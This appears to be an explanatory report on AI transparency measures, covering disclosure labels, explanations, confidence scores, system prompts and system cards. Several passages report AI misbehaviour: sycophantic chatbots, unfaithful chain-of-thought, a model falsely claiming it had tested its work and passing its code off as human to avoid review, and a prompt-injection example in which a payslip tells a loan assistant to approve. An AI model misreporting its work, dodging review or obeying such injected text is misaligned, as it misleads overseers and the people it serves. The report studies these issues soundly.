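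- a plain notice that the chatbot was AI and not human;
- a warning that "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong";
- the same warning, plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The plain notice had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. Both warnings about flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot, how objective they thought it was and their inclination to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw the warnings were about as convinced that they had been in the right as people who saw no banner, and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

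The warnings may still have made people slightly less self-righteous. The estimated reductions were 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, with confidence intervals extending to about 0.2, beyond the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues had set as the smallest effect of interest. Because every participant talked to the same flattering chatbot, the experiment also cannot show how much the flattery affected their judgement, or how much of that effect there was for the warnings to remove. The researchers rely on earlier experiments for evidence that flattery affects judgement.

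Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, also found that people can trust AI-generated text less and still be influenced by it. In the first of two experiments, Americans read a one-sided case for trickle-down economics written by ChatGPT. Some first read a warning that explained why AI-generated text can be biased or false. The warning lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general, but the article influenced their reasoning about as much as it did without the warning. ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes affected neither trust nor the article's influence. In the second experiment, correcting the misinformation after people had read it reduced its influence, and combining the correction with a warning before reading eliminated that influence.

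The purpose card worked when the flattery warnings did not because it told people exactly which position the chatbot would push, so they knew which arguments to discount. The flattery warnings said only that the chatbot "may" agree with them, and to act on that, people had to doubt that they were right. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a general warning may not feel personally relevant, and that flattery may work by making people feel understood, which the warnings did not change.

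### Why labels matter more for pictures than for arguments

People do not always know when AI has written something, so labels on written arguments could be more useful. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested such labels in 2024 with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers attributed the message to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or gave no author.

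The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points out of 100 on average, and the labels made no significant difference. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points. This time prior knowledge cannot explain the result, because the label gave most people new information. Only 31% of people who saw no label thought that an AI had written the message, compared with 94.6% of those who saw the AI label.

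Labels on images have had more effect. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-made images that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading, including posts implying that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. On average, labels cut belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. These averages include labels such as "False" and "Manipulated", which suggest a problem with the content. In the first experiment, the plain "AI-Generated" label cut belief by 0.14 standard deviations, about half as much as "Manipulated" did.

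Even that smaller effect is larger than anything Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results allow for a plain label on a chatbot. On their scale, 0.14 standard deviations would be a drop of about 3.4 points, and their confidence interval ends at about 2. (The comparison is rough, because one experiment measured belief in a claim and the other support for a policy.)

The best explanation is that a label helps when it tells people something new that matters to the judgement they are making. A picture of Donald Trump confronting police officers is evidence that he did so only if it is a photograph, so it stops being evidence for a viewer who learns that AI made it. But readers can weigh the reasons in an argument for paying student athletes, whoever wrote it. In the chatbot experiment, people already knew that they were talking to an AI, but its instructions were new to them and relevant.

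A more recent experiment fits this explanation. Fu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *From AI labels to trust*, showed 617 people an AI-generated video about the Pomodoro method, a time-management technique that works equally well whether a person or an AI presents it. A label on the video made it seem less authentic, but did not directly affect people's trust in it or their willingness to use or share it.

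The explanation is an inference from studies that also differ in other ways. Gallegos and colleagues described their AI as an "expert", which may have offset any distrust, and had corrected factual errors in the messages. Wittenberg and colleagues ran their experiments in late 2023, when fewer people had used generative AI. None of these researchers put the same label on both pictures and arguments.

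Labels also affect belief more than behaviour. The plain "AI-Generated" label did not significantly change how likely people said they were to share, like or comment on a post in either of Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments. People share posts for many reasons, and some, such as finding a picture funny, may not depend on whether it is real.

### True content and unlabelled content

Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading posts, so they could not distinguish a label that helped people reject false claims from one that made them doubt everything. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested true claims as well. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge 24 social media posts, half with AI-made images and half with human-made images. Half of the posts in each group made a true claim and half a false one.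 Some participants saw no labels, while others saw AI-made images labelled, either correctly throughout or with a third of the posts mislabelled.

| | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made image | People believed it less when labels were in use, so they judged better | People believed it less, so they judged worse |
| Human-made image | People believed it more, so they judged worse | No clear change |

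For false claims with AI-made images, labels raised the probability of a correct judgement only slightly, from 82.1% to 84.9%. The other changes suggest that people treated a label as a sign that the claim was false and its absence as a sign that it was true. They continued to do this when many of the labels were wrong.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues also calculated sensitivity, which measures how well people tell true claims from false ones. A general tendency to believe or doubt everything does not raise it, and it is the best measure in any of these experiments of the calibrated trust that the European Commission hopes for. Sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The difference was barely statistically significant, so labels may not have reduced people's ability to tell true from false, but they did not improve it. Even so, three quarters of the participants who saw labels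 wanted them on real platforms.

Two features of the experiment may have exaggerated the problem. The researchers told participants to identify false claims, which may have encouraged them to use labels as clues. The researchers also had to write most or all of the true captions for AI-made images themselves, because they could not find enough real examples. News organisations rarely illustrate true stories with realistic AI images, so for now a reader who distrusts such posts will usually be right.

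The extra belief in unlabelled posts is more worrying, because much false content uses real photographs out of context. It resembles the "implied truth effect" of fact-checking labels, in which people find unlabelled items more credible when other items carry a warning. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises research that found this effect even after researchers explained how the labelling worked. The evidence for AI labels is mixed, however. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that an earlier study by Altay and Gilardi of AI labels on news headlines found no such spillover. If the effect is real, it makes the EU's exemption for private individuals more harmful, since their unlabelled deepfakes would gain credibility from the labels on everyone else's.

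Labels can also lower the perceived accuracy of text. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, designed to look like a BBC news page. Half saw a note at the end that ChatGPT had generated the article. Those who saw the note rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale than the others did, and were less interested in the policy. But they supported the policy just as much, and were no more worried about misinformation in general. This is strong evidence that the effect is real and small, because the study used a random sample of the population, while most experiments on labels use volunteers from online panels.

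The pattern is less consistent across journalism as a whole. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (Licenji and Hoxha, 2026) reviewed 47 studies and found no general penalty for news attributed to AI. Only ten of the studies tested disclosure, and most of those found either no effect or an effect that depended on the circumstances. Readers seemed more sceptical when a disclosure implied that AI had done everything and did not mention human oversight. That scepticism is reasonable and consistent with Article 50's human-review exemption.

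### The cost of admitting AI use

People do seem to react when a person admits to using AI. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann tested how such admissions affect trust across tasks ranging from communications to analytics and art. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and each time people trusted someone less after learning that she had used AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The loss of trust was smaller, but did not disappear, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

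This is consistent with the finding that labels leave persuasion unchanged, because Gallegos and colleagues asked whether readers accepted an argument, while Schilke and Reimann asked whether people trusted the person who had used AI. A manager might agree with a report and still trust the employee less for having ChatGPT write it.

The trust penalty for disclosing AI use gives people a reason to stay silent, but Schilke and Reimann found that people lose even more trust if a third party exposes their use. If disclosure reduces trust by *D* and exposure reduces it by a larger amount *E*, someone who cares only about trust does better by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below *D*/*E*. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure, that threshold is one in two, and the chance of exposure for a lightly edited email or report is probably far lower.

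Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduces trust whether the disclosure is voluntary or mandatory, so a legal duty to disclose does not solve the problem. People who obey the rule would be trusted less than those who break it without being caught. The machine-readable marks that the EU and California require could make rule-breakers more likely to be caught. The loss of trust also gives EU publishers a reason to use the human-review exemption, either by reviewing AI-written articles properly or by calling a quick glance a review.

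Organisations that run persuasive chatbots have a similar incentive not to disclose. A campaign that shows people its chatbot's instructions persuades fewer of them and looks worse to those it fails to persuade, so few campaigns will do it voluntarily.

### Reminders in companion chatbots

Some laws, including California's SB 243, require companion chatbots to repeat that they are not human. The idea is that people who keep this in mind will become less attached to the chatbot. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo dispute this in a February 2026 opinion paper, described in the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They cite studies in which people in relationships with chatbots knew their companion was not human and became strongly attached anyway.

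They also think reminders could do harm. Some people confide in a chatbot because they expect it not to judge or tease them, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. A lonely person may feel worse when reminded that the one companion who seems to support her isn't human. Campos-Castillo warns that, in the most extreme case, a reminder that the companion does not exist in this reality could encourage thoughts of suicide in someone who wants to join it. One young person who died by suicide had expressed that wish in a final message.

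The argument that reminders are harmful is plausible but largely untested. A single message does not show that a reminder contributed to a death. There is also some evidence against the claim that people confide more in something they know is a machine. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes a small experiment in which 22 adults talked to two chatbots that used the same language, and they revealed more to the one introduced as human. But they were meeting the chatbots for the first time, and people who have talked to a companion for months may behave differently.

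The evidence in favour of reminders is indirect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found that people who saw a chatbot as more human-like reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. If reminders made chatbots seem less human-like, they might reduce that impact. But people can know that a chatbot is software and still experience it as caring or funny, so reminding them may not change how human-like it seems.

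Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. In their experiment, a plain banner described the chatbot as "AI, not human" throughout the conversation. The banner did not detectably change how much people trusted the chatbot, how understood and cared for they felt, or whether they wanted to use it again. This is evidence against the hope that such notices create emotional distance. There was also no sign of a backlash, but the researchers did not measure distress, and the participants were new to the chatbot.

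On present evidence, lawmakers should not expect much from reminding adults of something they already know. Young children may be less sure what a chatbot is, and these studies did not test them. SB 243's reminders also suggest that minors take a break, which might help simply by interrupting a long session. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not reject reminders altogether. They want researchers to study when chatbots should give or withhold them and, according to Michigan State University (2026), how best to word them.

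### Habit, real stakes and people who leave

Most of these experiments tested a single conversation, article or post. Under the new rules people will see AI labels every day, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even their purpose disclosure may have less effect as people get used to it. Familiarity with generative AI might also weaken a label's effect. In Wang and colleagues' study, the label lowered perceived accuracy less among the half of participants who first read a short text about generative AI and its growing use in news. But reading a short text is a poor substitute for years of experience, during which people might also learn which kinds of AI output to distrust.

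Participants also had little to lose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which people had been relatively easy to persuade in an earlier experiment, and Gallegos and colleagues avoided polarising ones. Someone deciding whether to accept a loan on an AI's advice might pay more attention to a notice, or might be too anxious about the money to read it. Ibrahim and colleagues used conflicts that mattered to people, but they asked participants whether they should apologise and did not check whether anyone did.

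The experiments provide little evidence about people who leave once they are told. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation. Only 15 of the 1,025 participants who reached a disclosure card quit before the chat began, ten of them in the purpose group, but all were taking part in a paid study. Outside an experiment, people can hang up when they learn that a caller is an AI, or close the window when they read that a chatbot is meant to change their minds. The notice would then have protected them completely, but a comparison of opinions among people who finished the conversation would leave them out.

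## Do explanations, sources and confidence scores help people judge an AI's answers?

A loan officer who knows that a recommendation comes from an AI still has to decide whether to follow it. In experiments, explanations, sources and confidence scores often change how much people trust an answer, but they rarely make people much better at spotting a wrong one. Genuine sources have helped the most, though few people open them.

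Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance: accepting an AI's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Suppose the officer reviews 100 recommendations, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong. These invented numbers show how an explanation can raise trust without improving her decisions:

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
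| Right recommendations accepted (of 60) | 42 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 40) | 16 | 24 | 10 |
| Total accepted | 58 | 74 | 60 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 66 | 66 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation leads her to accept eight more right recommendations and eight more wrong ones, so her accuracy stays at 66%. Researchers who surveyed her only about trust would count the explanation as a success.

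The result also depends on how often the AI is right. If an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, by *d* percentage points, the share of correct decisions changes by *d* × (2*p* − 1), where *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are right. The change is zero if the AI is right half the time. If it is right 95% of the time, a 10-point rise in acceptance adds 9 points of accuracy, even though the officer is less likely to catch the AI's errors. Several of the experiments below used an AI that was wrong half the time, so that persuasion alone could not improve people's results.

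Researchers first studied this question with older systems that made predictions or sorted things into categories. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI, whether or not it was right, according to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati's *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). In the same year Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant effect on trust, according to *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025). Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested in 2023 that results like these are mixed because explanations reduce blind acceptance when they make an answer easier to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also concludes from earlier research that an explanation's value depends on effort. For example, a link to the payslip behind an income figure saves the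 loan officer work, while a paragraph about the applicant's "overall profile" gives her nothing to check.

### Sources that people rarely open

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both explanations and sources. They gave 308 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI, and half the answers were wrong. Each answer had an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

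| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct overall (average of the two halves) | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources alone led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but they still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in accepted wrong answers.

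Explanations sometimes exposed a mistake. The wrong answer about Brazil was "yes", but its explanation gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way, and people did better with these than with consistent ones.

The experiment tested sources under favourable conditions, because the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Even so, people opened a source in only 22–28% of cases. People who don't open a link can still treat its presence as a sign of quality. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-generated search results to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Links raised trust in the results, and broken or invented links raised it just as much as valid ones.

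Ding and colleagues let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and gave them answers with relevant citations, random citations taken from other people's questions, or no citations. Random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Participants checked only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (about 10%), even though just hovering over a citation to see its web address counted as checking. Those who checked trusted the answers less, but they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

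People seem to check sources even less outside experiments. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Only about 1% of visits to pages with a Google AI summary led to a click on a source cited in it. The researchers counted only the first three links, and many searches are too trivial to need checking, but the figure is still very low.

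If a newspaper prints an error, a few careful readers can point it out and the paper can correct it for everyone. Many chatbot answers go to only one person, so if that person doesn't check the source, probably nobody will.

Better design might make checking easier, but there is little evidence so far. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches each claim in an AI's answer to evidence in research papers. The 26 participants trusted the AI less when they used the interface, but did not rely on the AI significantly less. A study this small could easily miss a modest effect.

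### Confidence scores

Confidence indicators were the feature that end users lacked most in Smith and colleagues' survey. They should help in principle, because a model's internal probabilities contain information that its text does not convey. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was correct. They then calculated how often a person gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 50%. People scored 59–60%, while the models' own probabilities scored 75–78%.

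In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People judged better when the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

Yet this did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, apparently because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A low confidence score is more useful to someone who can check the answer elsewhere. The loan officer can ask for another document or consult a colleague, but an applicant using the assistant outside office hours may have no one to ask.

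Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong, and let them check the answers using links and a web search. Some participants saw no confidence information. Others saw the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning or each word.

None of the three displays made people significantly more accurate, and all four groups got between 62% and 66% of the questions right. Marking uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scores for each reasoning step reduced web searches from 34% of questions to 25%. Villavicencio and colleagues interpret this as people relying on the scores instead of checking the answers themselves. But this group searched for 34% of questions when the AI was wrong and 16% when it was right, so they may have mainly skipped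 searches they did not need.

Poor confidence scores may explain the disappointing results. Villavicencio and colleagues used typical scores from a small model, GPT-4o mini, and note that such scores are often overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models give an answer a higher confidence score when it is presented as their own than as the user's. The gap was largest, at 26.8% on average, when the models expressed confidence in words.

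Companies also have a reason not to show uncertainty. In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting how confident the AI was in its statements lowered trust, even when some of the highlights marked high confidence. A search company that wants users' trust would therefore do better to add links, even broken ones, than to show uncertainty.

### Watching the model reason

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Palod and colleagues tested whether reading it helps people judge if the answer is right. They gave 125 high school graduates eight hard science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong, and paid a bonus for each correct judgement.

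| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, showing people an AI's full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. These figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that displayed reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. They also recommend showing arguments for and against an answer, the only format that noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong answers. The idea is sensible, but the seven-point drop could easily be chance, because each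 group had only 25 people and about 100 judgements of wrong answers.

Other experiments give better grounds for concern. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had relevant information that the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without seeing its reasoning and 81.7% after seeing a long version of it. In the same way, a loan officer who knows that an applicant is about to start a better-paid job could disregard that knowledge after reading an AI's reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who noticed an error in the displayed reasoning trusted the answer much less, but those who missed it trusted the answer almost as much as if the reasoning had been sound.

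Explanations do not always have an effect, though. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared two types of explanation with no explanation in a study of about 200 people, and found no difference in their confidence or in how much they said they relied on the AI.

### Why stated reasons may not be the real ones

An explanation can also mislead because it does not describe what produced the answer. A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by predicting what comes next, and nothing in that process forces the words to match the computation behind the answer. When they do match, researchers call the explanation faithful. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which written reasoning can be unfaithful, each with its own test:

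- The model has already settled on an answer and writes a plausible justification for it. Researchers can add a hint that changes the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it.
- Writing the text gives the model room for further computation, but the words do not describe that computation. Researchers can alter the text and see whether the answer gets worse.
- The exact choice of words carries information that a human reader cannot see. Researchers can paraphrase the text and see whether performance drops.

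Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took a different approach. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They asked 18 models for judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and for explanations. Other models then predicted each model's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

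gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for instance, the gain is 30%, because 6 of the 20 percentage points of error are removed. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some access to how they reach their answers.

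However, 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

A model's stated reasons are therefore better than none on average, but someone who receives a single decision cannot tell whether its explanation is one of the misleading ones. The observers were AI models, so people might learn more or less from the same text.

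Newer models' reasoning is not consistently more faithful. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its tests, though less in its more powerful models, according to Davies and Bearman. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was less faithful in some scenarios than that of an earlier model. GPT-6 Astra can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Users of the leading chatbots usually see only a summary of the reasoning, according to Palod and colleagues.

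### What would have changed the decision

The applicant with the paper form has no reasoning or sources to check. A counterfactual explanation could tell her how different data about her would have changed the result: "We would have approved you with €4,000 less debt." The EU's Court of Justice has suggested that this sort of information might satisfy the GDPR.

Suppose the bank's system approves anyone who scores at least 40 points. It gives one point for each €1,000 of annual income and four for each year in the current job. It subtracts two points for each €1,000 of debt, and eight from anyone who lives in a district where many borrowers have defaulted. The applicant earns €44,000, has been in her job for three years, owes €8,000 and lives in such a district:

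44 + 12 − 16 − 8 = 32

She is eight points short. With €4,000 less debt, she would lose eight points for debt instead of 16 and reach the 40 she needs. The explanation is accurate, short and useful, and the bank does not have to reveal its formula.

But it is only one of several true explanations. The bank would also have approved her if she had earned €8,000 more, been in her job two years longer or lived in another district. If the bank mentions only the debt, she will not learn that a different address would also have changed the decision, and she may never ask whether discriminating by address is lawful. A true counterfactual explanation can therefore omit the factor that most deserves a challenge.

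The explanation also leaves out the data the bank used. If she owes €4,000 but the bank's file wrongly says €8,000, she may read the sentence about debt as advice to repay a loan when she should be asking for a correction. The explanation doesn't guarantee approval later either, since the bank may change its rules while she saves. Some changes also affect several factors at once. Moving to a better-paid job would raise her income but reset her years in the job to zero.

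A language model that assesses applications has no simple formula like this one. If the bank asks the model what would have changed its decision, the reply may be as unfaithful as any other reason it gives. The bank should instead run the application again with €4,000 less debt, preferably several times because the output can vary, and see whether the result changes.

### Published system prompts

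A system prompt can show users how a company has steered a chatbot, even though explanations of individual answers may not mention it. For example, the bank might use the prompt to instruct its assistant to recommend the bank's own insurance. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a notice that included a chatbot's persuasive instructions roughly halved the chatbot's influence.

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reports that most companies keep their system prompts confidential, and that some instruct their models not to reveal them. Anthropic and xAI have published some of theirs. The paper's survey of 109 users found overwhelming support for transparency about system prompts. Users cared most about privacy protection and freedom from bias, and they also wanted some control over the instructions. But the low rates of source checking suggest that people who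 say they want to see system prompts may not read them. Published prompts may therefore be most useful to journalists and researchers.

xAI's chatbot Grok shows what outsiders can learn. In July 2025 it adopted racist personas and produced hate speech, which xAI blamed on "unauthorized changes" to the system prompt. Because xAI published the prompt's edits, outsiders could see it remove an instruction about politically incorrect claims on 9 July and add a similar one three days later. On 15 July it told Grok to form its own views rather than follow those of Elon Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Without the published edits, users could only have guessed why the chatbot's answers kept changing.

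The main arguments for keeping system prompts secret are that publishing them would help people get around safety rules or manipulate the model with hidden instructions, and would reveal proprietary methods. These are reasonable grounds for withholding specific security instructions, but weaker grounds for withholding instructions about political opinions or which products to recommend, which a company could publish separately. Secrecy is also imperfect because online communities extract system prompts and share them, so determined attackers may know instructions that ordinary users don't.

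A published prompt explains only part of a model's behaviour, because training also shapes it. Outsiders usually cannot confirm that the published text is the one in use. Businesses that build on a model also add their own instructions, which the developer's published prompts would not include. For the loan applicant, the most important instructions are probably those that the software company wrote for the bank's assistant.

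## What do developers and business customers need to know, and what are they given?

A software company builds the bank's assistant using a model that another company trained, so the bank and the software company each depend on what their supplier discloses. Model developers now publish hundreds of pages on what their models can do and how dangerous they might be, but much less on how well a model will do a particular job. Business customers also don't always hear when a model changes.

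The software company needs this information to choose a model, so it wants to compare accuracy and price on loan applications. The bank needs it to decide which uses are safe, since telling applicants the opening hours carries less risk than recommending refusals. Both want to know who is responsible if the assistant gets something wrong. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a bank that starts using a general chatbot to score borrowers becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, with a provider's duties. Both companies also need a plan for when the model changes, because test results from the old version may not hold for the new one.

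### From datasheets to system cards

Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. A datasheet explains why a dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, which uses suit it and who maintains it. A datasheet for a bank's past loans would show, for example, whether the records include applicants whom the bank refused. If they don't, a model trained on them has no evidence about whether those people would have repaid.

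Mitchell and colleagues introduced the model card in 2019, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. It is a short template for reporting a model's intended use, its limits and its test results. The results are broken down by group because an average can hide a serious problem. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 applicants and makes 50 mistakes. If 20 of those mistakes are among the 50 applicants who recently immigrated, the model is 95% accurate overall but only 60% accurate for recent immigrants.

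Model cards suited models with one task, such as detecting smiles in photographs. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and its behaviour also depends on the filters and instructions around it. Developers of the most capable models therefore started publishing system cards, which cover the whole released system. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this shift and notes that platforms such as Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, now host more than two million models and datasets. Most of these come from developers with far fewer resources for documentation than the leading companies.

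### What a buyer can learn from one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, first published on 9 June, is 319 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is for general use, while only vetted partners can use Mythos. The page counts below are approximate.

| Part | Pages | What it offers a company that builds or buys a loan assistant |
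|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | A short account of the training data; what happens when a safety filter blocks a request |
| Severe risks, such as weapons | 42 | Little directly, but it includes examples of careless work |
| Hacking | 12 | How hard it is to get around the cybersecurity filters |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias | 18 | How often the model refuses harmless requests; general tests of bias |
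| Safety of agents | 11 | How well the model resists instructions hidden in material it reads |
| Alignment | 119 | Tests of honesty, invented facts and careless checking |
| Model welfare | 34 | Almost nothing |
| Capabilities | 56 | Benchmark scores, including for finance, office work and many languages |

Hidden instructions matter to the bank because an applicant could put a line in a payslip telling the assistant to approve the loan. According to the card, Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside company's test of this type of attack, known as prompt injection.

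Some of the most useful warnings are in parts that a bank has little reason to read. In the pages on automating AI research, Anthropic describes one case in which the model falsely said it had tested its work from end to end, and another in which it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. The pages on chemical weapons include a finding that would matter to a loan officer who relies on the assistant's arithmetic. People testing an earlier version found that it presented calculated figures with equal confidence whether it had sourced, interpolated or invented them.

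The card also shows that a fix may not reach everyone who uses the model. The new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt of its own chatbot, claude.ai. A software company that uses the model through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another) writes its own system prompt, so it would have to add similar instructions itself. This could matter even for a loan assistant, because people in debt may be desperate.

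Anthropic specifies what happens when Fable's new filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, copying the model or developing frontier AI. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. By default, the API blocks the request and returns a reason. Developers can resend the request to another model or opt in to an automatic switch. If a company that makes loan-processing software overlooks this, a biotech firm's application could go unanswered.

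A buyer cannot learn from the card how well the model would assess the bank's applicants. None of the card's section headings mentions lending, and general bias tests cannot show whether the finished assistant treats borrowers fairly. Anthropic also ran most of the tests itself. OpenAI cautions in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

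The card contains little about how Anthropic made the model. Anthropic describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public internet material, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. It did not disclose the model's architecture or its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences in the corresponding part of the November 2026 card for Fable 5.2 (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The missing information matters less to a bank than accuracy does, but a software company comparing models might want to know whether the training data included the benchmarks it is using.

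System cards also change. On 25 June Anthropic corrected the summary of its card, which had called the risk from misaligned behaviour "low" when the body called it "very low". Anthropic lists such edits in a changelog, so a careful reader can follow them. But a bank that saved the card on the first day would have an outdated description of the safeguards two days later.

### What EU law requires companies to hand over

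The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems built on them. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(b) has required providers of general-purpose models to maintain up-to-date documentation and supply it to companies that intend to build those models into their own AI systems. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions for use, a duty that starts on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring.

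| Who receives it | About a general-purpose model | About a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Downstream developers: intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture and number of parameters, input and output formats, licence, how to integrate the model, type and origin of training data (Annex XII) | Deployers: intended purpose, accuracy, known risks, performance for particular groups where appropriate, human oversight, maintenance (Article 13) |
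| Regulators, on request | Further technical detail, including design choices, training methods, computing power and energy use (Annex XI) | Full technical documentation of design, development and testing (Annex IV) |
| Public | A training data summary | For most Annex III uses, an entry in an EU database |

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form that shows which items go to the European Commission's AI Office, to national authorities and to downstream developers. Companies that sign the code's transparency chapter promise to answer downstream developers' requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days, and to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports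 that the signatories include major AI developers.

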